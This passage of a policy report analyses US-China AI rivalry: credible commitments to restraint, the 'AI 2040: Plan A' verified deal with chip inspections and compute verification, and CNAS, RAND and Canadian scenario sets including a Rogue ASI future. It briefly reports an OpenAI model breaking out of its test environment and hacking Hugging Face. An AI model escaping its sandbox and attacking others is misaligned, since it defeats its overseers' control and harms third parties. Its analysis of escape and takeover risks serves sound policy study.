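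America probably can't reassure a rival completely, but it may not need to. A rival might doubt that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that America is on course to get one, or that America would use it to trample anyone. Suppose the rival gives each of these claims a 60% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance of trampling is then about 22%, and the 120 points that an attack would save in the earlier example shrink to about 26. That is still more than the 15 points the rival would lose by attacking. If America could halve only the last probability, the expected saving would fall to about 13 points and the rival would wait.

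Restraint might not have to last forever either, because a rival that expects to catch up needs protection only until it does. With *w* at 1 instead of 5, an attack would save 24 points, and an extra payment of 9 today would be enough to prevent it.

Patell and Guest identify two main difficulties. The "power shift problem" is that a signal has to indicate how America would behave with vastly more power than it has now. A fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied. The "type shift problem" is that intentions change. Presidents leave office, and power may change the people who hold it. No rival would want its survival to depend on the next election, and in Intelligence Rising, new American presidents often dropped their predecessors' agreements.

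Public promises have both problems. They work by penalizing a government that breaks its word, but in the two-period example the penalty would have to exceed 125 points, which is more than the total the two countries share in the first period. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited. Other governments usually punish bad faith by refusing to cooperate next time, but a dominant country might no longer need their cooperation.

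America could instead try to show that it was sincere by accepting a large loss in advance, but a dishonest leader could do the same. In the example, an honest leader gains only 10 by avoiding an attack, because it gets 375 instead of 365. A dishonest leader that avoids the attack and then breaks its promise gets 500, a gain of 135, so it would accept any loss that an honest leader would accept. Patell and Guest likewise doubt that purely informational signals would work well, because an aggressive country could wait until it was strong enough to trample.

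More promising measures would change what America could do later. A rival would want to know whether it could verify that a measure was in place and whether America could undo it. The table applies those two tests to some of the main options.

| Measure | Could a rival check it? | Could America undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Yes | Yes, by accepting damage to its reputation |
| Large cost paid in advance | Yes | No, but the payment doesn't limit what it does later |
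| Rules and staffing for the government's use of AI | Only in part | Yes, by changing the rules or the staff |
| Respect for sovereignty written into the AI's specification | Only with access to the model and its training | Yes, by retraining it |
| Hardware that prevents certain capabilities | Perhaps, by inspecting the chips | Only by replacing the hardware |
| Guarantees that make trampling impossible | Perhaps, depending on the design | Not if they work |

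An AI's specification is a document that sets out how it should behave. A state could easily publish one that forbids attacks on other countries' sovereignty, but its rival would have to confirm that the AI running in military data centres had been trained on it and that there was no other AI elsewhere. Gruetzemacher and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they proposed building guarantees of independence into the AI itself.

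Hardware limits look better, since replacing a large stock of chips takes time and a rival might notice. Checking compliance could be easier under a proposal by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who want a cartel of leading states and companies to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance by using distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to lucrative markets. A rival could then concentrate its inspections on the military systems, though it would still have to worry about civilian systems secretly put to military use.

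Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for measures that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. In principle these are the best answer to the commitment problem, because they work even if America's intentions change. Some of the more ambitious ideas, such as escrow mechanisms and AI that automatically degrades, depend partly on technology that doesn't exist yet. Guarantees also face a political obstacle, because one strong enough to convince Beijing would require Washington to give up much of the advantage it had raced to obtain.

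For the hardest case, in which America is certain to get powerful AI first, they favour combining many policy measures with technical breakthroughs. Even then, they say only that the commitment might become credible. Most of the options that pass both tests in the table need some form of inspection, so America probably couldn't do this alone, and restraint starts to resemble the verified deal in *Plan A*.

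A promise of restraint would also have to cover companies, which do most of the work on powerful AI in America. Rivals may not distinguish them from the government. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Since then the Pentagon has awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If Washington promised restraint while an American company kept working towards superintelligence, Beijing would have good reason to question whether the promise applied to that company.

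## AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario of a verified deal

Patell and Guest's strategy of restraint depends on a rival believing that America will keep its word. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a deal between the United States and China that should hold even if neither side trusts the other. They count each other's chips, watch each other's AI research and can destroy each other's newest data centres if the deal collapses.

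The AI Futures Project announced the scenario in *AI 2040* in July 2026. It describes what the group thinks should happen, not what it expects to happen. In the scenario, the deal between the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The 2030 date is the median forecast of Thomas Larson, who led the project. Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence sooner.

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt it. Together, these figures give a 4–17% chance that the world follows the plan and comes through safely. Kokotajlo recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

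"AI 2040: Plan A" has America make only good decisions in order to show what those decisions would achieve. Astral Codex Ten explains that everyone else has to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when they would benefit from doing so.

### How Washington comes to propose a deal

Congress passes an AI Transparency Act and other modest reforms in 2027, but the companies keep racing. By 2028 AI dominates the presidential election. A series of frightening incidents convinces the US government that it is losing control of the situation, but its analysts still warn that China would gain a dangerous advantage if America slowed down alone.

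On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo goes through the five options that the candidates debate, from fastest to slowest.

| Option | What America does | What happens to China's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Plan D | Races at full speed | China races too |
| Plan C | Slows down by a few months, within its lead of about six | China keeps catching up |
| Plan B | Slows down a little and holds China back | America uses export controls, cyber sabotage or missile strikes |
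| Plan A | Continues cautiously under a verified deal | China accepts the same limits |
| Plan S | Agrees with China to shut down AI development | China shuts down too |

Plan B would have been the most likely route to sabotage or war. A president who wanted more time for safety but distrusted Beijing could start with strict export controls, find that they weren't enough and move on to cyberattacks. To Washington, at least, each step would look like a small addition to the one before.

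The scenario does not specify who wins the election. The new president chooses Plan A and proposes it to Beijing, so the country in the lead makes the first offer. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, China asks for a treaty and America turns it down.

Under the deal, America gives up its lead and most of its research secrets, China gives up its chance of overtaking America, and both let foreign auditors into some of their most valuable facilities. China accepts partly because it shares America's worries about the speed of change, and partly because it is losing and an enforced tie would improve its position.

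Kokotajlo is less sure about China's real leaders. He thinks they probably believe that time is on their side and don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously. While they hold both views, they have little reason to want a deal. They might change their minds after more incidents like the one in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. They might also conclude that America's advantage in chips will keep the US ahead until superintelligence arrives.

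He guesses that America would be harder to persuade, since a country in the lead can easily decide that things are going well. The Chinese side had this problem in the Optimal China game. *Plan A* avoids the problem by making the American president wise.

Kokotajlo has an argument aimed at American hawks who doubt that AI will escape human control. He argues that if the president and a company's chief executive fought over who commanded a superintelligence, the winner might end American democracy. Other countries would be terrified of the result, and their fear could start a world war.

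The deal also has to come early. Kokotajlo said in July 2026 that his group had run about 100 wargames. In quite a few of them, America and China agreed to unplug their data centres, but usually after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue.

### Counting the chips

In *Executive summary*, a reader's outline of the plan, the two governments first declare their computing power, and then the world stops training new models while negotiators work out the details. The halt lasts about six months in 2029.

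New chips are fairly easy to control, because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and a few factories make them. Nearly all of these companies and factories are in America, China or countries that depend heavily on one of the two. The two governments tell the companies to sell only to licensed customers, and send auditors to the factories to check.

Existing chips take more work to find. Most of them sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and inspectors can trace many of the rest through sales records. AI 2040: Plan A estimates that these methods would find 98.5% of existing chips. Owners then move the chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which the other country can inspect.

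The missing 1.5% could still be a large number of chips. Based on *AI 2027*'s estimate of China's computing power in mid-2026, it would equal 45,000 H100s. If China's total doubled every year until mid-2029, it would equal 360,000.

Smuggling makes the chips harder to count because, as Kokotajlo points out, Beijing may not know where all the smuggled chips in China are. Even if it wanted a deal, it might be unable to prove that it has no secret project. He would therefore either enforce America's export controls properly or repeal them.

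### What inspectors watch

The deal's central rule bans a runaway intelligence explosion, much the same process that MAIM is meant to deter. The two governments set a ceiling on how capable AI may become and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches top human experts, and use it to work out how to make more advanced systems safe. If they haven't solved that problem by 2040, the pause can continue.

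A ceiling on capability is harder to check than the number of chips, so the deal separates two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres run finished models for customers, and most of what customers do there stays private. R&D data centres train new models and run experiments, and American and Chinese auditors make sure the companies log all of this work.

Training requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, so an inference data centre with slow connections between its chips is very inefficient for training. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how inspectors could also check the computations a data centre runs. Devices on the network record what the computers send, the operator commits to those records in advance, and inspectors rerun a random sample of that work on isolated machines.

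Random checks can be powerful even when inspectors look at very little. If 1% of the records concealed forbidden work and inspectors reran 500 of them, their chance of missing all of it would be

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

This works only for computers the inspectors know about. The first set of equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and installing it would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

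*AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, proposes making almost all AI research public, which is more than the inspections require. It calls this "total research transparency". Anyone could read the code, follow the experiments or pay to run their own. Model weights would stay secret, because a stolen model would help terrorists and covert projects.

To protect the model weights, the data centres limit outgoing information to about one megabyte a second. At that speed, stealing a 10-terabyte model (a hypothetical size) would take 116 days. But the data centres publish everything they send out, so a thief would have to hide the weights among legitimate reports. If the thief used 1% of the traffic, the theft would take about 32 years.

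Research ideas are much harder to contain, because people can memorise them. AI 2040 roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under Plan A. If auditors saw everything but published only edited reports, 47% would leak. Even if researchers had to live inside the data centre and could send nothing out, 14% would leak.

"AI 2040: Plan A" chooses publication, the leakiest of the three options, because it treats bad regulation as a bigger worry than secret projects. Under the other two, a few officials would have to judge whether a new kind of AI was safe, with advice from companies that want to sell it. Publication would let rival companies and academics find the mistakes. It would also weaken the reason to race, since a company that discovered a better method would have to share it immediately.

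This gives each state a far better view of its rival than satellites could. It also gives away most of what the leading country knows, and "AI 2040: Plan A" predicts that the top American companies and much of the US government will dislike it.

Other countries join a group called the Consortium over a year or two. America and China consult them from the start, especially those with AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain. In return for following the rules, they get access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Each government, rather than a global regulator, regulates its own companies, and the other governments can see whether it is doing so.

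### If the deal breaks down

Computing power keeps growing under the deal, so AI could advance dangerously fast if the two countries fell out over Taiwan after several years and started racing again. Kokotajlo roughly guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. With a hundred times as much, a step to superintelligence that would have taken a year before the deal might take about five weeks.

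"AI 2040: Plan A" proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side destroys the other's new data centres if the deal collapses, returning both to roughly the computing power they had when they signed. Each side could give its rival a kill switch, or build its data centres in a country the rival can easily reach. America might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. The rival could then destroy an empty building without attacking American or Chinese soil.

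MAIM also threatens a rival's data centres, but the attacker acts alone and the target may not know what would trigger an attack. In Plan A, the two sides agree on the targets and the method beforehand, which ought to make an attack less likely to grow into a war. Kokotajlo thinks the countries might well fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway if the deal failed.

The penalty grows more severe each year. If computing power quadrupled every year for five years, the chips from before the deal would make up only about 0.1% of the total. Destroying the rest would wreck an economy that had come to rely on AI for nearly all its work. That prospect would deter most governments from cheating, but it would also make them reluctant to carry out the threat over a minor violation, and acting on a false alarm would be disastrous.

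Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought objects to letting this computing power pile up, and calls it "dry tinder". *Additional Research for Plan A* suggests a version that restricts computing power instead of algorithms, which should also be easier to enforce. This version would presumably slow economic growth and reduce the reward for staying in the deal.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a generally favourable review, leaves open whether the deal would make things worse overall if it failed and a faster race followed. By then, researchers would know more about making AI safe, which might offset the danger of the faster race.

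### An economy that nearly doubles every year

The buildup continues on a far larger scale than anything a rival could see today. In 2032 the United States is allowed 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s. The Consortium lets production of both grow fourfold each year, and demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. If the U.S. robot limit also quadrupled each year, it would pass 5 billion by 2035.

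American output grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033, and governments limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans are in paid work. The rest live on a "citizen's dividend", a regular payment that goes to everyone and rises in value with computing power.

| Annual growth | Size after 5 years | Size after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.7 times | 14 times |
| 60% | 10 times | 110 times |
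| 80% | 19 times | 357 times |
| 100% (one doubling) | 32 times | 1,024 times |

The reviewer considers the range in the first two rows more likely. In the scenario's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold over the 2030s, an average of 70% a year.

Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the dividend rises 64-fold, from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, while the economy grows less than fourfold. The sums are adjusted for extreme deflation, which may explain part of the difference.

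Growth this fast could easily frighten a rival, especially if the two sides grew at different speeds. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America would gain on China by a factor of 2.5 / 2 = 1.25 each year. After ten years, it would be

1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3

times as large relative to China as when they started.

The Consortium therefore limits production and confines AI-run industry to special economic zones, which all parties monitor. Similar zones fuel an arms buildup in *AI 2027*, but in *Plan A* China can check that an American robot factory isn't making drones, and knows roughly how many robots the factory will produce next year.

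Equal growth still leaves a problem, because the absolute gap between the two economies widens. Suppose America's economy starts at 150 and China's at 100, both invented figures. After five doublings they are at 4,800 and 3,200. America's is still only 1.5 times as large, but the gap has grown from 50 to 1,600, or 16 times China's original economy. To accept this, Beijing would have to care more about the ratio than about what America could buy with the difference.

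The reviewer expects limits on robots to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while America would object to limits based on how many robots each country already has. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. The reviewer would leave robots out of the first deal and add them a year or two later.

### Secret projects and small computers

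A country that hid 1.5% of its chips could try to build superintelligence while everyone else waited. *AI 2040: Plan A* calculates that this would take more than a decade, and a comparison with *AI 2027* shows roughly why. In that scenario's figures for August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's computing power and China has 10%. A covert project with 1.5% of China's share would have about 1/133 of OpenBrain's computing power, so by Kokotajlo's rule its research would be about ten times slower. If OpenBrain needed a year to reach superintelligence, the covert project would need about ten.

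The covert project would finish much sooner if research depended less on computing power. If a tenfold cut in computing power only halved the speed of research, the project would need a little over four years. It would also benefit from the algorithms that everyone else was publishing. The reviewer worries about this too, because "AI 2040: Plan A" relies on plausible but uncertain guesses about how much computing power such a project needs.

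A more basic objection is that somebody might discover how to build superintelligence on ordinary computers, and inspectors would then be watching the wrong buildings. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies that such breakthroughs have been rare. People have long thought about AI that works more like a brain without much success, which suggests that it is hard.

That is reasonable evidence about human researchers. But in *Plan A*, vast numbers of expert-level AIs also do research in the 2030s, and they could try far more ideas than people ever have. The regulations would have to steer these AIs away from dangerous ideas, even though no one would know in advance which ideas were dangerous.

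Consumer electronics are another possible loophole, since someone could try to assemble a large AI system from them. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports the authors' suggestion that governments could limit sales, redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI, or both, if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level.

*Plan A* doesn't expect inspections to work forever. Chips and algorithms keep improving, and once a university laboratory could train a dangerous AI, this kind of deal would be impossible. Arms control agreements also tend to collapse. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and it expired in 2026. *Plan A* therefore aims to finish the difficult research within a decade or so, while the deal still holds.

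### Whether governments would want it

A reader commented on the announcement that the scenario misunderstands politicians. The reader argues that most of them treat AI and China as separate subjects, and would need to accept a particular theory about superintelligence before a deal with Beijing made sense. *Plan A* leaves the AI companies in private hands, but the reader thinks politicians who accepted that theory would probably nationalise them, which would be simpler and more popular.

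Kokotajlo partly agrees with a related criticism from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argues that domestic concerns may drive AI policy more than the race does. Many Americans want to regulate AI whatever China does. Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Chinese companies learn a lot from American ones, so slowing American research would also slow theirs. This sequence would require less of Beijing at the start, and America would have tried out the rules before negotiating over them.

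He also thinks political opinion can change very quickly. The Trump administration opposed nearly all AI regulation, then used export controls to stop the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models because it feared people could get around the model's safeguards. The Soviet Union and America became allies within months of Hitler's invasion in 1941, and their officials planned the war together while Soviet spies were stealing atomic secrets.

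These examples show that governments can reverse themselves, but both required less of Washington than *Plan A* would. Restricting an American company doesn't take any trust in China. The wartime allies faced an enemy that was already attacking, whereas under *Plan A* the two governments would have to cooperate against a danger that many officials still doubt.

### What Washington and Beijing have actually agreed

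In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement was useful, but it included no inspections and set no limits on the AI either country could build.

AI has since become a larger part of the relationship. Xiao (2026), in *Trump and Xi's Beijing summit must confront the AI cold war*, expected the rivalry over AI to shape some of the most important conversations at the May 2026 summit. A later meeting planned for Washington was also due to cover how to govern AI. But by early December 2026, the two countries had no deal to count each other's chips, admit each other's auditors or limit how capable their AI could become.

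The clearest move towards *Plan A* came from inside the American companies. Soon after the scenario appeared, about 1,000 employees signed a petition saying the government should be able to slow AI development and coordinate a slowdown with other governments. According to Kokotajlo, OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. A president can more easily propose a slowdown if the companies say they would accept one, but the petition doesn't commit Washington or Beijing to anything.

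Engineers would probably have to start developing the monitoring equipment before either government had decided that it wanted a deal. Astral Codex Ten estimates that development would take one or two years, and Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. To have the equipment ready by then, engineers would have to start between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027.

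## Scenario sets from CNAS, RAND and a Canadian government exercise

*Plan A* follows a single course of events, so it doesn't show how much would change if one country led by five years or if AI stopped improving. The scenario sets from CNAS, RAND and a Canadian government exercise describe several possible futures. In some of them, a state that has fallen behind tries to catch up, and in others it attacks.

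All three are sets of written scenarios, not games with rival teams. Jacob Stokes, who wrote *Superpowers and AGI* for CNAS, describes his method as "informed speculation". RAND's analysts wrote their scenarios themselves. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) ran the Canadian exercise with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day in Ottawa in March 2025 discussing scenarios that the organisers had drafted. Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota of CIGI wrote up the results in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

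### What the scenarios vary

Stokes defines AGI as AI that can perform at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. He assumes that it is imminent or already exists, and doesn't forecast when it will arrive. His four phases differ in who has AGI. He also lists five ways in which AGI could shift power between America and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control, and the political effects that follow. These could easily have opposing effects on a country's power. For example, a country might grow richer and better armed while mass unemployment destabilized its politics.

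Stokes doesn't say how many tasks would be enough for AGI, so Beijing could believe America was close while Washington believed AGI had already arrived.

The scenarios in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, differ in how centralised AGI development is and who gains from it. Development is centralised if a few projects control the technology, and decentralised if many companies and countries can build it.

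The Canadian organisers used three variables: which of five paths AI follows to 2030, ranging from a stall to superintelligence; whether people can reliably control it; and whether the frontier has many developers, two or only one. They developed five scenarios from the 30 possible combinations.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Can people control it? | Who is at the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026 | Yes | Many companies and countries |
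| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, but short of AGI | Mostly | Many, adopting it at different speeds |
| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence | Yes | Two or more companies or states |
| Hyperpower | Superintelligence | Yes | One company or state |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence | No | One or more AIs |

Superintelligence appears in 6 of the 30 combinations but in 3 of the 5 scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose extreme cases because governments tend to neglect them, so the amount of war in the results is not a forecast. They consider it highly unlikely that anyone could control a superintelligence by 2030, but included the possibility because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

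They left out a scenario in which AI stays at the level of AGI, because they expect superintelligence to follow almost immediately. The owner of the first AGI could run many fast copies of it. If they are right, Stokes's phase in which only one country has AGI might last a few weeks, leaving a rival hardly any time to carry out the plans he recommends for it.

### Futures in which the follower catches up

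Rivals catch up most easily in AI Stall, where the leader stops advancing. Companies in most countries reach the frontier, and the competition shifts to who uses AI best. Armed forces with AI pull further ahead of those without it, but the balance between the superpowers hardly changes. The Ottawa participants still had many concerns, including terrorism, foreign interference through AI companies and unrest over lost jobs. They did not predict that one great power would attack another's data centres.

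RAND's "Cold War 2" reaches a similar balance while AI keeps improving. According to RAND's summary, which geopolitic.ro (2025) reprinted, decentralised development could empower America's rivals, especially China. Judging by the name, the likely result seems to be a long competition between two well-matched powers. The original Cold War is a somewhat reassuring precedent, because the Truman administration considered a preventive war in 1950, the year after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, but rejected it.

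In "Chinese Surprise", a vignette in the earlier RAND study *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a Chinese breakthrough shocks America as Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, did in 1957, and America has to catch up. The comparison implies that America would respond by investing in its own technology. After Sputnik, it founded NASA and the research agency now called DARPA and spent heavily on science education, and it did not bomb Soviet launch sites.

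Many Americans also came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, when in fact America was ahead. The mistake led to more missiles but not to a war, which is encouraging for anyone who worries that governments will misjudge each other's AI. The comparison is imperfect, though, because coming second into orbit was humiliating but didn't threaten to leave America permanently defenceless. If American officials thought a Chinese AI breakthrough would leave them permanently defenceless, they might do something more drastic than improve science teaching.

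In Precarious Precipice, countries that are quick to adopt AI overtake slower ones in wealth and military power, which gives the slower ones an obvious reason to speed up. But a government that automates too much may come to depend on systems it doesn't understand, and its officials may gradually lose influence over decisions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that any country could stay at the safest level of adoption while its competitors went further.

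This future could also turn violent without AGI. A sudden advance might let one country find and destroy the mobile nuclear missiles that another relies on to retaliate after a first strike. The participants added that if nobody knew whether AI would keep improving, energy and hardware would gain strategic value and could become a cause of conflict.

China's reaction would also depend on how it sees AI. CNAS's report considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is a mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a collection of comments by its experts, likewise describes the American and Chinese AI strategies as dramatically different. If the Chinese government cared mainly about using AI throughout its economy, it could respond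 to an American lead by spreading cheaper models of its own, and would have less reason to risk a war over who builds AGI first.

### Futures in which somebody attacks

In one version of Hyperpower, America controls the only superintelligence. Some of the Ottawa participants thought this would tempt rivals to disrupt it early with first strikes. Several called nuclear confrontation the main risk, and one expected that an adversary might start it before the power gap became too big. The same reasoning led the runners-up in Intelligence Rising to attack, but the Ottawa officials and researchers reached it through discussion rather than in a competitive game.

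Some participants thought America, as the leader, might also attack, using its new advantage to destroy its enemies. Others foresaw a struggle inside the country, including a military coup.

The participants also thought that a mistaken belief that America had superintelligence could start a conflict. America might agree to destroy its AI, then only pretend to do so and continue in secret. A rival that expected this might attack even if America had honestly given up its AI.

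Stokes also considers an American attack on China if China has reached AGI or is about to. His options for intervening range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres. Officials would work out beforehand what intelligence would justify using force. The French news article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes him as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

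William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that attacking Chinese data centres over their possible future use would be the height of recklessness. Stokes's findings partly support this objection. If AGI isn't Beijing's main goal, a large new Chinese data centre probably serves some other purpose, and American officials would need unusually good evidence before treating it as a threat. Planning can still be useful, because an exercise might show that no realistic amount of evidence would be enough. But if the plans leaked, Chinese leaders could conclude that AGI was more important than they had thought.

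CNAS expects the AI race to raise the risk of military conflict or disaster in several ways, but it doesn't treat war as inevitable. It wants Washington to both compete and coordinate with China, and to accept that the two aims will always be in tension. Trump and Xi made a small start on coordination at their meeting in May 2026, when they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks on AI.

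In Hypercompetition, two or more powers have superintelligence and none can safely defeat another. This happens only because no power was confident enough of its lead, or of surviving a counterattack, to strike first. If each side's AI also assessed the other side honestly, the result could be a stable standoff. Participants thought that misjudging the balance could lead to pre-emptive attacks, and the scenario's text describes the early period, before the sides reach an equilibrium, as the most dangerous.

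In a different version, superintelligence belongs to five private companies, two in America, two in China and one elsewhere. Their governments either leave them alone or have fallen under their control. The companies first launch cyberattacks on one another and may later use their governments' armed forces. Diplomats who had spent years negotiating limits between states would then need to negotiate with the companies instead.

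### The same lead, but a different response

RAND's "The New '90s" and the American version of Hyperpower have almost the same starting point, with centralised AI development and America ahead of everyone else. In RAND's scenario, other countries trail much as they did in the decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, which China used to modernise its armed forces. Participants in the Ottawa exercise, however, expected a rival to consider nuclear war.

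The scenarios differ mainly in how long the lead lasts. In the Canadian scenario, whoever controls a superintelligence has "effective omnipotence" over everyone else and uses it to hold back competitors, so they cannot catch up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trailing state values catching up at 100 and permanent domination at 0, and that an attack on the leader's programme, with all the damage it would bring, is worth 30. If *q* is its chance of catching up peacefully, it should wait as long as

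100*q* > 30.

In the scenario The New '90s, a state that puts its chances at 60% will build its own AI, while in Hyperpower, a state that puts them at 5% will attack.

Once the leader has a working superintelligence, an attack will almost certainly fail, so its value might drop from 30 to 1. Even a 5% chance of catching up, or of being treated well, is then worth more than fighting. The follower is therefore most tempted to use force during the fairly short period when it has given up hope of catching up but still thinks it can stop the leader.

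The Ottawa group also considered a scenario in which China controls the only superintelligence. Some participants called this "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and they identified no benefits. They feared a third world war and the annihilation of Taiwan. Yet they mostly recommended diplomacy, such as asking China to share its AI or forming alliances to press for safe terms of use, because they recognised that a direct confrontation would probably fail.

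Their sympathies may also have played a part. They regarded America as an ally and thought that shared values would make its superintelligence less dangerous, so they may have found it easier to imagine China striking America first than the reverse. Stokes's report is a useful corrective because it shows that a former White House official takes the possibility of an American first strike on China seriously.

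| Future | Who is behind | Likely response | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slow adopters | Adopt AI | The frontier has stopped moving |
| Cold War 2 | Nobody by much | Long competition | Many can build AGI |
| Chinese Surprise | America | A national effort to catch up | A lead can be closed |
| The New '90s | Everyone except America | Trail behind | The leader doesn't threaten their survival |
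| China close to AGI (CNAS) | America | Consider sabotage or strikes | China can still be stopped |
| China has AGI (CNAS) | America | Steal or copy it, or consider strikes | A copy would restore the balance |
| Hyperpower, America in control | China | Possible first strike | The lead will be permanent |
| Hyperpower, China in control | America and its allies | Diplomacy | It is too late for force to work |

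Some of these responses are inferences from the scenarios' conditions, especially in RAND's futures. The table also makes the choice look simpler than it would be, because a government wouldn't know which scenario it was in. If it saw a large buildup across the Pacific, it might think it was in Chinese Surprise when it was in AI Stall.

Stokes advises America to prepare to reverse engineer or steal Chinese AGI, but this helps only if a country that gets the technology several months late can still recover. It also requires spies who are good at stealing technology, and Stokes notes that America hasn't organised its intelligence agencies for that job in decades.

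The Ottawa participants discussed whether China would conceal its superintelligence or reveal it in a show of strength, like a nuclear exercise. A public demonstration would be more destabilising at first but would allow other countries to respond. If China kept it secret, they might notice only that the country was doing remarkably well in medicine, trade and technology, and learn why too late to respond. Secrecy could therefore avert a preventive war, because the trailing country would already have been defeated by the time it realised it was losing.

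### An accident that stops the race

In RAND's "The Corked Bottle", several actors are developing AGI when a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt development. The accident convinces the leading state to stop too, so the trailing state neither catches up nor attacks.

Rogue ASI also begins with an AI that nobody controls, but it ends in human extinction. The two futures differ in how capable the AI is when it fails. The Corked Bottle requires an accident bad enough to frighten every major government but mild enough to leave them able to act, and nobody can plan on getting one like that. In the Washington game run by the AI Futures Project, the players agreed on a shutdown, but most thought it came too late.

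The Ottawa group considered what governments could do in an emergency, including using electromagnetic pulses to destroy electronics around the world. Participants acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation and the collapse of society. They much preferred an international agreement to prevent such an AI from being built. The agreement would have to be in place before an accident, even though an accident might be what persuades governments to sign it.

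### What a middle power can do

Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian policy research network, argues that Canada's government should plan for AGI because the country will probably not build it, though some Canadians conclude the opposite. A country without a leading AI company can't slow the race by slowing its own development, but the result would still affect it. The network also notes that more than 30 members of parliament and senators have called superintelligence a national security priority.

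Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible not to prepare. That is about 1% a year, and governments routinely plan for less likely disasters. They divide the preparations into "no regrets" policies that would help in most futures, such as better cyber defences, and "necessary bets" that matter mainly in one, such as an international ability to enforce a ban on superintelligence. They recommend starting on both, because a treaty can't be negotiated at short notice.

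The domestic measures are the most convincing. Canada would not need anyone else's permission to keep critical systems off outside networks, store essential knowledge on paper and stockpile supplies. One participant compared these measures to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams. Paper records and spare supplies would be just as useful after an ordinary cyberattack or a long power cut.

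A middle power has much less control abroad than at home. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed and the alliance weakened, some participants said that the pragmatic approach was "to hope to be on their good side when they develop ASI", which isn't much of a strategy. Participants also wanted better early warning, which Canada could get partly by sharing information with its allies. Warning is less useful to Canada because it could do little in response, but it would at least allow Ottawa to activate its emergency plans.

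Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments outside the race to draft agreements that the leading powers could join later. They also suggest that an international organisation that includes rival military superpowers might control the most advanced AI. Each member could threaten to retaliate if another tried to seize the AI. This arrangement might protect even the citizens of democracies better than control by their own government. One participant said that nuclear deterrence is just mutual destruction unless the two sides talk. The write-up therefore recommends agreed protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", which resemble the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

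A middle power could usefully draft such rules, but it would struggle to make anyone accept them. In the Optimal China game, China had far more leverage than Canada has and still failed to get a pause. Countries that supply something essential are better placed. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

Hosting data centres is another way to become important to the leading powers, but it can also make a country a target. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres hit the Gulf states that hosted them. A Canadian government that hosted Chinese data centres under *Plan A* would gain a place in the negotiations and access to the AI, but if the deal collapsed, the American missiles would land in Canada. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) also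 warns that today's investments could create dependencies that are costly or impossible to reverse, and raises the question of which AI systems belong in which countries.

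## How well wargames and scenarios predict what states do

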